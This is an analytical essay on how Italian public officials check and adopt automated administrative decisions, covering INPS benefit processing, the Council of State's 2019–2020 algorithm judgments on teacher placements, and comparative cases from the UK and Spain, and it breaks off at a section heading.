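# What Public Officials Must Know to Check and Adopt Automated Decisions

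## What does it mean for an official to adopt an automated decision?

Public administrations make decisions about particular people and firms, such as granting a benefit, refusing a permit, ranking bidders for a contract or picking a taxpayer for audit. In many countries, software now does part of this work. It may calculate a score, rank applicants, flag a file, recommend an answer or draw up the finished decision. Each of these results is an *output*. An official or body with the legal power to decide *adopts* an output by making it their own binding decision, whether after an afternoon reviewing the file or with a single click.

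An automated system is said to have a *human in the loop* when a person takes part in the process and can confirm, change or reject the output. The term doesn't specify what that person actually does. An official who adopts outputs without any examination that could find an error is *rubber-stamping* them, and this can look the same in the records as a careful check.

Italy has no statutory definition of an automated administrative decision, although its highest administrative court has ruled on such decisions several times since 2019. In *Italy*, the national report for a comparative study of the subject, Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) found only a general provision that authorities should work with automated and telematic tools. Their own broad working definition includes cases where a person makes the final decision but the machine's contribution is decisive.

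### One application, from the form to the decision

INPS, the Italian social security agency, runs a benefit called Prestazione Universale on a trial basis from January 2025 through December 2026. It pays up to 850 euros a month on top of the attendance allowance, a state payment for people who need constant help. Applicants must be at least 80, receive the attendance allowance, have a very severe need for care, and present a certificate showing no more than 6,000 euros on the ISEE, an official index of household means.

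The applicant fills in an online form that includes a household questionnaire. INPS's *Prestazione Universale* (2025), a message of 5 May 2025 to the agency's local offices, describes the next steps. Central software looks up the certificate and the allowance, compares the declared household with the national population register, and searches INPS's archives for the disability record of any relative the applicant named. Local offices see only the files that the software could not complete or that failed at least one check.

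When a file fails a check, an official takes over and can contact the applicant or the advice body that helped with the form. If there is no certificate under the limit, the office sends a rejection and types the reason into a free-text field. If the applicant can prove that a valid certificate exists, the official overrides the check by hand (the Italian verb is *forzare*, "to force") and records a specific reason. The override can have an expiry date, for problems that will take time to resolve. On the questionnaire, the official either upholds the applicant's declaration or confirms the software's result. Confirming the software's result changes the points that count towards the applicant's level of need.

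Someone must clear every anomaly before the file goes to INPS's medical-legal centre, which assesses the need for care. Successful applicants then get a decision stating the start date and the amount. The local office still checks receipts month by month before it releases any arrears.

A person can change the result at several points, but almost all of them apply only when a file wrongly fails and reaches an official. If a file wrongly passes, for example because the archive still shows an allowance that should have stopped, it goes on to the medical stage without any local official having looked at that requirement.

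Software can also stop an application before there is a decision for an official to adopt. INPS's *Aggiornamento della domanda di assegno sociale ordinario* (2026) describes the new online form for a different benefit, the means-tested social allowance. The form fills in marital status and citizenship from public archives, and the applicant can correct them. Its blocking checks stop applicants from continuing unless they enter a date of arrival that fits the requirement of ten years' residence in Italy. An applicant stopped at this point has no refusal to contest, and officials have no file to examine. INPS plans to revise the income section next so that the form can check entitlement against INPS's income archive while the applicant is filling it in.

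### Written rules and learned rules

Comparing a certificate with a limit of 6,000 euros is a task for a *rule-based system*, which is software that applies fixed instructions written by people, so the same input always gives the same result and somebody can trace how it was reached. *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration* (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023) describes these as if/then systems whose operation is set in advance. This makes them suitable for legal use but also very rigid, so they are fit mainly for routine tasks that involve no discretion.

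In a *machine-learning system*, the decision rule is derived from data, and even the developers may be unable to read it. INPS once used data-mining software to score the credibility of workers' medical certificates, and Galetta and D'Ancona recount that the Italian data protection authority penalised INPS for it. An official who doubts the 6,000-euro check can look up the limit and the certificate, but there may be no comparable rule to look up for a score drawn from patterns in past cases.

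Fantoni and Rallo (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale nel settore pubblico*, a study of 21 Italian administrations, make the same distinction between deterministic systems, which are generally easy to explain, and neural networks, which are opaque. But a rule-based system is traceable only for someone who has the instructions and can read them, and a clerk in a local office may have neither the instructions nor the ability to read them. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, also questions whether access to the source code is enough to make a system's logic intelligible.

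### Advising and deciding

Systems also differ in how much of the decision the software makes. A *support tool* informs an official who then formally decides, while other systems produce the decision itself. For example, when an Italian business files a notice that it is starting up, the municipal one-stop shop checks that the declarations are complete and consistent, and if they are, it issues the receipt automatically.

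Whether an official or a system makes the final decision has legal consequences. Galetta and Pinotti argue that the general provision on digital tools is a sufficient basis for automating steps within a procedure, such as taking in applications or processing data, but not for automating the final decision. Real systems often fall between these two cases. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of migration and asylum systems, Palmiotto (2024) argues that existing legal categories fail to capture this variety.

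In the Prestazione Universale, the software is a support tool when a file fails a check, since an official investigates and may overrule the software. When a file passes, the software has in effect settled the administrative requirements. The label therefore fits a particular output better than it fits a whole system.

The two distinctions are technically independent, since fixed rules can merely advise and a learned model could be left to decide alone. But Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 allows public bodies to use artificial intelligence only to support their activity, with a person keeping the power to decide. The law takes its definition of an AI system from the EU's AI Act (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), and that definition requires the system to infer how to produce its outputs. A system that only compares an amount with 6,000 euros makes no such inference, so it probably falls outside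 the AI law and under the older rules of administrative procedure.

### Present use in Italy

According to Galetta and D'Ancona, the tax authority uses machine learning to look for suspicious patterns. A tool called VeRA cross-references taxpayers' data to support audits of their financial relations. It produces a selection of taxpayers to examine further, not a tax demand. For this kind of use, the data protection authority requires qualified staff to assess each selected taxpayer's overall position before summoning anyone.

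The 2023 Public Contracts Code goes further. It requires contracting authorities to use automated procedures, where possible, to evaluate tenders, so an automated output can determine who wins a contract. It also requires a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision.

INAIL, the public body that insures against accidents at work, uses its accident data to build systems that predict the risk of further accidents. It also has AI systems that automate tenders and contract management. A step in a tender can become a decision about somebody in particular, while a risk forecast may never do so.

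Much of what Italian administrations call AI is more modest than this. Fantoni and Rallo cite a survey published in June 2025 by the Agency for Digital Italy, in which over 60% of projects included chatbots or virtual assistants, and 42% aimed to improve operational efficiency. A chatbot that explains an application form doesn't make a decision that an official could adopt. This section concerns the smaller group of projects whose outputs are used in decisions with legal effects.

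### The law behind the signature

A public body can decide only where a statute gives it the power. *The Italian Administrative Procedure Act* (Law 241 of 1990) requires each authority to determine which of its units handles each kind of procedure. The head of the unit must then assign every case to a responsible officer. This officer establishes the facts and adopts the final decision if he or she has the power to, and otherwise passes the file to whoever does. A court can annul a decision made by the wrong body.

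Under the Act, when the person who signs a decision is not the officer who gathered the facts, the signatory must give reasons in the decision for departing from the officer's findings, but not for accepting them. When the findings come largely from software, this probably makes it easier to agree than to disagree. The INPS procedure also favours agreement, though less strongly. Officials must give a specific reason to override a check, while the message for a missing attendance allowance supplies the wording of the rejection.

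Lawyers also separate *bound* from *discretionary* decisions. In a bound decision, the statute fixes the conditions, such as whether an applicant is 80, and the authority must act accordingly. A discretionary decision leaves the authority room to weigh interests. Automation in Italy has mostly developed around bound decisions, although Galetta and D'Ancona read the Public Contracts Code as not excluding AI from discretionary ones. A bound decision can still require expert judgment, for example on whether somebody's need for care is "very severe", even if the benefit follows automatically once that is established.

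Nearly every individual decision, bound or discretionary, must state its reasons, meaning the facts and points of law that determined it. These reasons show a refused applicant what to contest. They matter even more in welfare cases, because the Act exempts benefit applications handled by social security bodies from the usual duty to warn applicants of a coming refusal and let them reply. An applicant for the Prestazione Universale may therefore first learn of a mistake from the rejection itself.

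Reasons also give a court something to review. In Italy, the regional administrative tribunals (*tribunali amministrativi regionali*, or TAR) hear challenges to administrative decisions first, and appeals go to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. According to ACA-Europe's *Administrative Justice in Europe*, these courts can annul a decision for breach of law, excess of power or lack of competence, and can ask whether the authority knew all the relevant facts and acted reasonably. As a rule, they cannot substitute their own assessment for the authority's.

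According to the European e-Justice Portal, Italy's ordinary courts hear cases about "individual rights", and its administrative courts hear cases about "legitimate interests", meaning a person's interest in the proper use of public power. If the law fully sets the conditions for a benefit, the benefit will usually count as an individual right, so an applicant who is refused it would normally go to an ordinary court. But the leading Italian rulings on algorithms come from the Council of State, an administrative court, because they arose from software that assigned teachers to schools.

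### Three things an official might know

People who call for "expertise" in checking outputs tend not to distinguish between knowledge of the law, of the subject matter and of the system. The attendance allowance check shows how different these can be.

The legal test is whether the applicant is entitled to the allowance, while the software checks whether INPS's archive shows a payment. The answers usually agree, but INPS's message mentions people who have won a legal dispute and are still waiting for the money, and others whose payments are suspended. An official who knows the law knows that the decision depends on entitlement. One who knows the subject matter, here how disability benefits work in practice, knows that someone can be entitled for months without being paid. But unless the official also knows how the system works, they will take "check failed" to mean "not entitled", when the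 check has only found a missing payment.

Knowledge of the system also goes out of date. In May 2025 the central check accepted only the ordinary version of the means certificate, not the version that counts a narrower household. In June, INPS revisited the validity of the narrower version in *Prestazione universale* (2025), and its brochure for applicants, *Prestazione Universale*, lists either version. When guidance changes, an official handling a file that failed the check has to know the new rule and whether anyone has updated the check to match.

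No single person at INPS needs to have all of this knowledge. Four central departments, including those for disability benefits, technology and medical-legal matters, issued the May message, while the officials who force or confirm a check work in local offices. Procurement has the same difficulty. Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that the Public Contracts Code can be read as requiring each authority to have someone who can explain its algorithm to bidders. They reason that an official who can explain a decision can reasonably confirm or reject it. That seems right about understanding the system, but someone who can explain a scoring formula may know nothing about bridges, and so may not notice that the highest-scoring bid describes a bridge that could not be built.

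An official can sometimes rely on another body's approval of a system instead of understanding it themselves. Italy's Court of Cassation, the top ordinary court, accepts automatic detection of traffic offences only where the device has technical approval, so the officer who issues a speeding fine does not need to know how the camera works. Most systems that score or rank people have no equivalent approval.

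The law treats the official as the author of the decision. Under Law 132/2025, the official remains "solely responsible" for measures in which the administration has used AI, and the duty to give reasons applies whether the facts came from an interview or a model. Yet the official may be unable to follow how the system produced its output, and people tend to defer to a system even when other information contradicts it (*automation bias*). In the allowance case, the official can correct the error with a phone call and a look at the payment records. But an official who receives only a risk score may be unable to explain it, even after reading the whole file and with a thorough knowledge of the law.

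## What did the Italian Council of State decide in judgment 881/2020 and the cases before it?

The Council of State decided that Italian public bodies may automate their decisions if they can explain the software, the decision still belongs to the body with the legal power to make it, and somebody can check the result and reject it. The court set out these conditions in two judgments of 2019, *Sentenza 8 aprile 2019, n. 2270* and *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*, and consolidated them in judgment 881 of 4 February 2020. Carloni (2020), in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, points out that neither the Digital Administration Code nor the Administrative Procedure Act provided for automated decisions, so the judges had to derive the rules from general principles.

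### The hiring plan and the transfers

Law 107 of 2015, a school reform known as *La Buona Scuola* ("The Good School"), authorised the Ministry of Education to hire teachers on permanent contracts through an extraordinary national plan. "Phase B" filled the vacancies left after an ordinary round of hiring. "Phase C" then added posts to widen what schools could offer and to cover absences of up to ten days. Each teacher made one application for both phases and ranked all the provinces of Italy by preference. Those qualified to support disabled pupils also said whether they preferred a support post or an ordinary one. The statute required their placement to follow their ranking of provinces, trying their preferred type of post first in each province.

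The teachers in the 2270/2019 case were on the ranking lists for upper secondary schools. In September 2015 they got phase B offers in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. A few weeks later, in phase C, colleagues with lower scores got the subjects they wanted in their home provinces.

Judgment 2270/2019 concerns the hiring plan, while judgment 8472/2019 concerns a separate 2016 procedure for transfers between schools. Chiusi (2020), in the Italian chapter of AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, reports that software sorted 210,000 transfer requests and that the newspaper *La Repubblica* put the number of teachers affected at 10,000. Some teachers in Puglia ended up in Milan instead of elsewhere in their own region. Two teachers with autistic children had to move from Calabria to Prato, in Tuscany.

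Software that worked perfectly could still have given a lower-ranked teacher a better post, because phase C opened new posts after phase B had already placed the higher-ranked teachers. The Council of State treated the two phases as a single procedure, since the teachers had applied once for both and all their contracts had the same legal start date. For transfers, the Court of Cassation has accepted that a collective agreement can assign posts by a criterion other than score, according to Unidprofessional's *Procedura mobilità docenti*. An official who received a teacher's complaint would therefore have had to work out whether the code, the data, the order of the phases or the rules themselves had caused the result.

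### The source code

In 2016 the national coordinator of Gilda, a teachers' union, asked the ministry to disclose the algorithm used for the transfers. The ministry handed over a memorandum. Its first five pages summarised the rules, and the rest described the software in three steps (preparing the input, assigning areas and schools, and publishing the results) and gave some sample cases. The union's lawyer objected that the description left out conditions in the collective agreement on transfers.

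The memorandum had come from HPE Services, the private company that built the software under contract. The covering letters that TAR Lazio (2017) listed in judgment 3769/2017 show that one directorate of the ministry registered the company's document on 9 September and forwarded it to the directorate for school staff the same day. So the contractor seems to have written the ministry's explanation of its own procedure.

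The ministry refused to release the source code, arguing that it was not an "administrative document" and that copyright protected it. The court rejected both arguments. The software alone determined which post each teacher got, so the whole administrative procedure, from gathering the facts to the final act, took place inside it. The court therefore classed the software as an administrative act in computer form, which the people affected have a right to see. This held even though a private company had written the software, because the ministry had commissioned it, held it and used it for a public purpose.

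Gilda then had computer experts from two Rome universities examine the code. According to the union's summary of their report, published by the regional news site Molise Tabloid, the first phase of the transfers used COBOL, an old business language, and the other three used C. The experts called the code bloated and redundant for such a simple task, and thought several programmers had worked on it over the years to different standards. They also found that some lines were missing.

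The union had commissioned the report and was fighting the ministry in court. The published summary also doesn't identify any instruction in the code that sent a particular teacher to the wrong place. As the experts argued, bloated code is more likely to contain errors, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show what went wrong.

The experts did not receive a description of the database, technical specifications or any of the files that the program read from or wrote to. They couldn't tell how the teachers' data had been prepared, or even whether the ministry or the company had run the program, so they concluded that a complete check was impossible. They were already specialists and had a court order behind them, so more technical skill would not have helped. Even a well-trained official would have needed the missing records.

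### The TAR Lazio turns against automation

The same regional court, which had earlier asked how the software worked, soon objected to its use at all. In judgment 9224/2018, it held that there had been no real administrative activity, because the ministry had handed the whole procedure to an "impersonal algorithm". It said that no procedure was complicated or large enough to justify this, and that an algorithm could never secure the guarantees of the Administrative Procedure Act, such as participation and access to the file. The algorithm also produced no reasons, so neither the teacher nor a reviewing judge could follow how the ministry had reached its decision, and this damaged the constitutional right to a defence in court. *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019) reports the court's judgment 6606/2019, which quotes the 2018 judgment at length.

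Judgment 10964/2019, from September 2019, rejected full automation more bluntly. Chiusi quotes the court as holding that even perfect software cannot replace an investigation by a physical person, and as calling full automation a "deleterious Orwellian perspective". The court allowed software only an auxiliary role.

By September the Council of State had taken a different position. The earlier one was hard to sustain for a procedure with hundreds of thousands of applications and fixed criteria. If it had become settled law, it would have been easier to say what officials must know, because an official who has investigated a case personally can compare the output with their own findings.

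### Judgment 2270/2019: the algorithm as a rule

In judgment 2270/2019 the Council of State welcomed automation for serial procedures, which process large numbers of applications using data that are certain and provable, and leave no room for discretion. It said public bodies should in principle be encouraged to let software lead directly to the final decision in these procedures, because software is quicker and prevents negligence or bad faith by officials. According to the court, Article 97 of the Constitution, on the sound running of the administration, even calls for this kind of sorting to be done without human intervention.

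It could take this view because it treated the technical rule in an algorithm as a general administrative rule that people wrote and the machine merely applies. The rule therefore has full legal force and must be public, reasonable and proportionate like any other administrative rule. Since a computer has no discretion, the rule must contain a definite solution for every possible case, however improbable. The administration exercises any discretion it has when it designs the software, and must then keep testing, updating and improving it, especially if the system learns from data. The software as a whole is an administrative act in computer form, as the TAR Lazio also concluded in the access case.

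On this view, people do almost all their work before the first application arrives, so an official who adopts individual outputs has little left to do.

The court attached two requirements. The first is *knowability* (*conoscibilità*), which means that people must be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. Because the formula isn't written in legal language, it must come with explanations that translate it into the underlying legal rule, in a form that citizens and judges can read. The second requirement is full judicial review, which covers how the software was built, how people entered and managed the data, whether the data were valid, and whether the rule itself is reasonable.

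The court ruled against the ministry. Nobody could tell why teachers high in the ranking had been passed over, and the court held that this was enough by itself to invalidate the procedure. It also found the results irrational. Teachers with many years of service had been sent hundreds of kilometres away, to areas they had never requested, which appeared to contradict the statutory requirement to follow each teacher's order of preference.

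By then the ministry had corrected the assignments. In August 2017 an interim order had required it to reassess the claimants' positions "with precision and rigour", setting aside the computer's results, and a year later the regional school office gave the claimants posts in upper secondary schools. The court took this as indirect confirmation that the original results were wrong. The correction also suggests that officials could correct an individual result without an explanation of the code. They needed the ranking, the teachers' preferences, a list of vacancies and the statutory rule.

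### Judgment 8472/2019: the algorithm as a tool

The ministry brought the next appeal after the TAR Lazio upheld a challenge by teachers who were hired in phase C and then fared badly in the 2016 transfers. The ministry argued that the algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its own directives. In judgment 8472/2019 the Council of State dismissed the appeal but replaced the TAR's reasoning. *L'algoritmo nella formazione della decisione amministrativa* (2021) records that the court decided two parallel cases, 8473 and 8474, on the same day.

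The judges dismissed references to Orwell and asked for an unemotional approach. They repeated most of what the court had said in April about the benefits of automation. But whereas the court had then reviewed the algorithm as a rule, they now described it as a way of organising work and a tool for conducting the procedure and establishing facts, subject to the checks that apply in every administrative procedure (point 10). Whoever uses such a tool has to answer for what it does.

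In point 11 the court added that discretionary decisions, like bound ones, could "in the abstract" benefit from automation, above all when they depend on technical assessment. The court didn't need to settle this, because the transfers followed objective criteria. It gave no example of a discretionary decision that software could properly take.

The court set out the conditions in points 12 to 16. It again required knowability. In judgment 2270/2019 the explanations were for citizens and judges, but now the court said that transparency is owed both to the people affected and to the administration that uses the algorithm. It attributed this to its earlier ruling, though the earlier text hardly spells it out. The purpose of knowability had been to verify that the results complied with the law, and it now also covered the criteria and assumptions behind them. Software companies could not plead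 confidentiality, because by supplying tools for the exercise of public power they accept the transparency that goes with it.

The next requirement is *attributability* (*imputabilità*). The decision must be ascribable to the body that holds the power to make it, and this body "must be able" to verify that the algorithm's choices and results are logical and lawful. Point 14 is stricter, since it requires the administration to guarantee a check of the results after the software has run, and there must always be a centre of responsibility capable of carrying it out. The court was worried about liability and cited a 2017 European Parliament text on robots, according to which the traditional rules no longer identify who should pay for the damage once a machine decides autonomously.

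The court took the principle of *non-exclusivity* from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under this principle, a decision that significantly affects a person must not rest on automated processing alone. The process must involve a person who can check, validate or refute the automated decision. The court identified this with the "human in the loop" model.

The last principle is *non-discrimination*. An algorithm may discriminate even if people can know and understand it and it isn't the only basis for the decision. In that case, someone has to correct the input data, and the court observed that this requires the cooperation of whoever instructs the machines. This is the court's clearest acknowledgement in the judgment that the administration will depend on technical people for part of its task.

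Applying these principles, the court found that the ministry had merely assumed that whatever the algorithm did was lawful. The algorithm's compliance with the law must always be proved and explained "on the technical level", at least by setting out what instructions people gave the software and how it operated. The lack of transparency was enough to invalidate the procedure here, whereas in the April case the claimants had proved particular breaches of the law. In *Tribunale Bari, sezione lavoro, sentenza del 30.05.2023, n. 1565* (2023), a case on teacher transfers, a labour court likewise held that an administration cannot presume a procedure lawful merely because it entrusted the data to an AI system.

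The ministry also lost on a point unrelated to the software. Support teachers had to stay in that type of post for five years. The transfer plan waived a comparable three-year rule for other teachers but made no exception to the five-year rule for support teachers, and the court found this to be unequal treatment. Software that followed the plan correctly would have reproduced the inequality. A programmer checking it against the plan would have found no error, and noticing the problem required knowledge of the law on teachers' posts.

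### Judgment 881/2020

This account of judgment 881/2020 relies on Marchetti's *La garanzia dello human in the loop alla prova della decisione amministrativa* (2021), which doesn't name the parties or report who won. The Sixth Section, which had also decided the two earlier cases, issued the judgment less than two months after 8472/2019. Marchetti describes it as consolidating the two earlier judgments, and she finds knowability in point 10, non-discrimination in point 11 and non-exclusivity in point 11.2.

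On her account, the conditions for which lawyers cite judgment 881/2020 were already in place by December 2019. In her summary of the case law, automation is permissible and useful, including for decisions that involve at least technical discretion. A public body doesn't need a specific statute before using an algorithm, she says, because the algorithm is a way of organising how it exercises a power it already has. This position is more permissive than Galetta and Pinotti's view of automated final decisions.

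In 8472/2019 the court refused to apply every procedural rule in the Act mechanically to algorithms, and Marchetti concludes that citizens lose the right to be heard in automated procedures. She finds this defensible for standardised decisions with little discretion, but not for measures that harm someone and leave the authority real choice. The loss also makes decisions harder to check, because a teacher given an absurd posting knows at once that something has gone wrong, while an official who never hears from the teacher has to discover it from the data.

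### A human contribution, but how much?

The court never explained how the human contribution it required in December fits with the absence of human intervention it had praised in April. The judges seem to have noticed the difficulty. In judgment 8472/2019, they repeated the earlier passage encouraging software that leads directly to the final decision, but left out the sentence linking the absence of human intervention to the Constitution.

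The April judgment placed the human contribution in the design of the software, but the December judgment requires a check of the results and a person able to refute the decision itself. Careful design beforehand provides neither, so locating the human contribution there doesn't quite reconcile the two judgments.

Having an official examine every output would certainly satisfy the December judgment. But spending one minute on each of the 210,000 transfer requests would take 3,500 hours, and a minute is probably too short to find any mistakes. Longer reviews would bring back the delays and opportunities for negligence that the court had praised software for removing.

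Officials could also do something in between, such as checking a sample, looking into anomalies before adopting the whole list, or reopening a case when somebody complains. The court didn't choose among these options. It asked for a contribution "capable" of checking, which suggests that it didn't expect a person to go through every output. Still, if the administration must guarantee the check, a power to intervene that nobody ever uses can hardly be enough. Later courts have kept the requirement. In 2022, for example, the regional court for Campania insisted on human control of the procedure (Sforna, *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi*, 2023).

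Marchetti thinks the Council of State went beyond EU law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions but has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. She considers these exceptions wide enough to cancel the protection. In her reading, the Italian judges held that a fully automated decision affecting people's rights is unconstitutional in itself, and so they protect citizens better than the GDPR does.

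She seems right about the effect, since in 8472/2019 the court required a human contribution without mentioning any exception. The constitutional basis is more doubtful. The word "unconstitutional" appears in neither of the 2019 judgments, and the December judgment presents non-exclusivity as a principle of European law, derived from Article 22. The TAR Lazio, rather than the Council of State, used the Constitution to argue against automation. Perhaps the Council of State meant to set a higher standard. It may also have left out the exceptions because, in the court's summary, the ministry's grounds of appeal didn't raise them.

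This would matter if Parliament authorised some type of fully automated decision. A statute can use an exception in Article 22 but cannot override the Constitution. Such a law would be invalid on Marchetti's reading. On the narrower reading, it could stand as long as it contained the safeguards the regulation requires.

### Does the official have to be a technician?

Under these judgments, the holder of the power must be able to verify the algorithm's results, and the administration must know how the algorithm works. The court also remarked that building an algorithm takes technical, computing, statistical and administrative skills as well as legal ones. Together, these points could be read as requiring the person who signs the decision to have all those skills, though the court's remark was about building the algorithm.

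However, the remark about skills doesn't support this, because both 2019 judgments make it as a concession. The court reasoned that building an algorithm may take several disciplines, but that the administration must still provide an explanation that turns the formula into a legal rule people can understand. That explanation is meant for readers without those skills. The judges also said that courts must be able to review every component of an automated decision. They evidently didn't think judges had to learn programming to do this, since a court can appoint an expert.

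The duty to verify also falls on a body, which the court describes as the "organ" that holds the power and a "centre" of attribution and responsibility. A ministry can verify something if one of its departments can, or if it has hired someone independent to do it. The judgments do not require the official who adopts the output to be personally able to read code.

It follows strictly from the requirement that someone in the administration, or working for it, must be able to explain how the software reaches its results, because otherwise the body cannot verify them. The body must also hold the instructions and the data, since the court expects it to prove that the software operated lawfully. Whoever checks a result must be competent to judge both its lawfulness and its logic, because a person who cannot recognise a wrong answer is not "capable" of refuting it. The competence needed therefore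 depends on the decision, and in the teachers' case it was mostly knowledge of the placement rules and the vacancies.

The court left open how to check that an explanation of the software is accurate. An official who relies on an explanation is checking outputs against a description that may be wrong or incomplete, which was the union lawyer's complaint about the memorandum in 2016. To find out whether the description is accurate, someone has to compare it with the code, which takes a technician, or test the software on cases with known answers. People who know the rules can do most of the testing, if they can run the program and work out the right answers by hand. The judgments therefore imply that someone involved needs some technical competence, at least when the administration accepts the software and each time somebody changes it.

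Marchetti goes further and makes a policy argument. In her view, the human who must control the system appears to be the official who uses it. She doubts that officials have the mathematical and computing skills to do this even for fairly simple rule-based software, a category in which she includes the school algorithm. She fears that officials without those skills will in effect end up controlled by the system they are supposed to supervise. She calls for public bodies to recruit experts and build up these skills in their workforce, but she doesn't insist that every official have them. Where an official lacks the training, she suggests that the private developer should help while the system is in use as well as during its design.

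The developer, HPE Services, could have answered the ministry's technical questions about the transfers. But the ministry would then have relied on the company to find faults in its own product, with nobody on the ministry's side able to tell whether the answers were complete. For the court to be able to accept a check as the administration's own, at least one technically competent person involved should probably be independent of the supplier.

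Many Italian administrations may still fall short of this. For *The Machinery of Government*, Huyskes interviewed 14 officials, technologists, lawyers and others between 2022 and 2024. An informant at the data protection authority told her that administrations often buy a product without realising that it contains an algorithm. A computer specialist who had worked for INPS said that the administration hires lawyers and, at best, economists, and that computer specialists, including the interviewee, had come in through agreements with private companies. One large government agency replied to a request for information that it "did not use algorithms, only computer systems".

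Huyskes approached 35 people, most of whom didn't take part, and several of the strongest statements come from the one informant at the data protection authority. She had also co-founded an observatory that campaigns for transparency about public algorithms. Her interviews show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. An administration with this problem would have to find out which of its decisions depend on an algorithm and who holds the documentation before training the officials who sign decisions.

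## What does an official need to know to check an output?

An administration that knows which of its decisions depend on software still needs somebody who can find the wrong ones. The Council of State asked for a person capable of checking, validating or refuting the output, but didn't specify what checking involves. An official has to answer at least five questions: whether the input data are right, whether the rule in the software matches the law, whether the software applied the rule correctly, whether the result makes sense in this case, and whether the system is reliable for cases of this kind. Each question requires different knowledge, so an official who can easily answer one may be unable to answer another.

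### The five questions in practice

HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. In 2024 it ran a pilot to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office compared claimants' names with airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. In a larger rollout between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start of each one. Many of these claimants were eligible. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, shows a failure or a near miss on almost all of the five questions.

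The input data recorded people's intention to travel. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so someone who cancelled a trip could still appear to have left. Others flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and across the land border, where no airline recorded their return. An official who compared the flag with the database would have found that they matched, because the database was also wrong about the person. To doubt the database, the official has to know how its records are made and what they leave out. This isn't really technical knowledge, and someone who had worked at an airport might have it when a programmer didn't.

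To check whether the rule matches the law, an official must know the law well, including its exceptions. HMRC understood that a long absence doesn't prove that somebody has moved abroad, and it used the matches only as a reason to ask. In Spain, a ministry program called BOSCO, which checks applications for a discount on electricity bills, applied a rule that didn't match the law. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* gives the example of a widowed pensioner who applied on the ground of low income. She might have qualified through her status even with an income over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. An official who only compared her income with the limit would have rejected her too.

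Civio, a Madrid non-profit, learned of BOSCO's errors from ministry documents and dozens of calls from rejected applicants, according to its *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). It wanted the source code so that it could look for further errors, but Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, didn't order the code's release until *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). So people who know the rules and hear from rejected applicants can find mismatches with the law without the code, although they can't be sure they have found all of them.

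Software can also apply a different rule from the one its users intend. In HMRC's pilot, the matching covered absences in the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it unintentionally went back five years. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as before, so HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. To check for this kind of error, an official needs the instructions and a few cases whose answers they can work out independently. In HMRC's case, reading the dates of absence in a handful of files would probably have been enough.

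HMRC's staff checked the result by looking in payroll records for signs that the claimant had worked in the UK during or after the supposed absence. In the pilot, this removed 12% of the matches before anybody contacted the claimant. The check takes some judgment, because a payment may be an occupational pension or come from an international employer, and company directors can be on a UK payroll while living elsewhere. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the rollout. When they weren't available, it brought in temporary workers, decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension.

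The National Audit Office estimates that 54% of the matches HMRC investigated in the pilot were ineligible claims, against 38% in the rollout. The two figures are hard to compare. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents. It had also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so some of the claims it counted as ineligible may have belonged to eligible people. An official who wants to know how often a system is right therefore has to ask how people decided which of its outputs were right.

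### An admissions formula

Marchetti imagines a university that ranks its applicants by computer. The software multiplies the admission test result by 5, the school grade by 6, and a number for the difficulty of the applicant's school by 3, then adds the three products. The university admits the top 10% of applicants.

Score = 5 × test + 6 × grade + 3 × difficulty

She doesn't specify the scales, so suppose that test scores and grades both go up to 100 and that a school's difficulty is 1, 2 or 3. Anna scored 80 on the test and had a grade of 85 at an easy school (difficulty 1). Bruno also scored 80 on the test and had a grade of 84 at a hard school (difficulty 3).

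Anna: 5 × 80 + 6 × 85 + 3 × 1 = 400 + 510 + 3 = 913

Bruno: 5 × 80 + 6 × 84 + 3 × 3 = 400 + 504 + 9 = 913

The difference between the easiest and hardest schools, two steps of difficulty, therefore adds as much to the score as one grade point. Someone who read only the formula could easily miss this, because a multiplier of 3 looks substantial next to 5 and 6. But difficulty adds at most 9 points to a score that can reach 1,109. If the university had measured difficulty on a scale up to 100, the same multiplier could have added 300 points.

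Substituting the values into the formula takes only basic arithmetic. Deciding whether the weights are reasonable takes knowledge of the schools, since an 84 at Bruno's school may be a much greater achievement than an 85 at Anna's. Whether the university may consider the type of school at all is a legal question.

The official can check the rest of Anna's result in the same way. Suppose her school reports averages out of ten and somebody enters her grade as 8.5. Her score falls to 454, about half of what it should be, and anyone who sees that score beside a test result of 80 will wonder why. If somebody types 83 instead of 85, she loses 12 points and nothing looks odd. The official can catch that error only by comparing the entry with her school certificate.

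Suppose instead that the programmer has swapped the weights for the test and the grade. Anna now gets 908 and Bruno 909, and an official who recalculates either score by hand will find the mistake. But an applicant with 82 in both would get the same score under either version, so an official who tested only that case would conclude that the software works. Somebody has to choose the test cases with possible errors in mind.

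Even if Anna's score is correct, her admission also depends on everyone else's scores, because the university admits a percentage of applicants. An error in another applicant's file can push her out. If she and Bruno tie for the last place, the formula can't rank one above the other, and the official needs a separate rule for breaking ties.

Marchetti's doubt about whether officials could control even rule-based software seems exaggerated for this formula. It is more convincing for the software that assigned teachers to schools, because each posting depended on the preferences and rankings of thousands of other people and nobody could recalculate one on paper. To check a posting, the official needs a programmer who can follow the case through the code, and needs to know enough to ask about the right case.

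### The same university with a trained model

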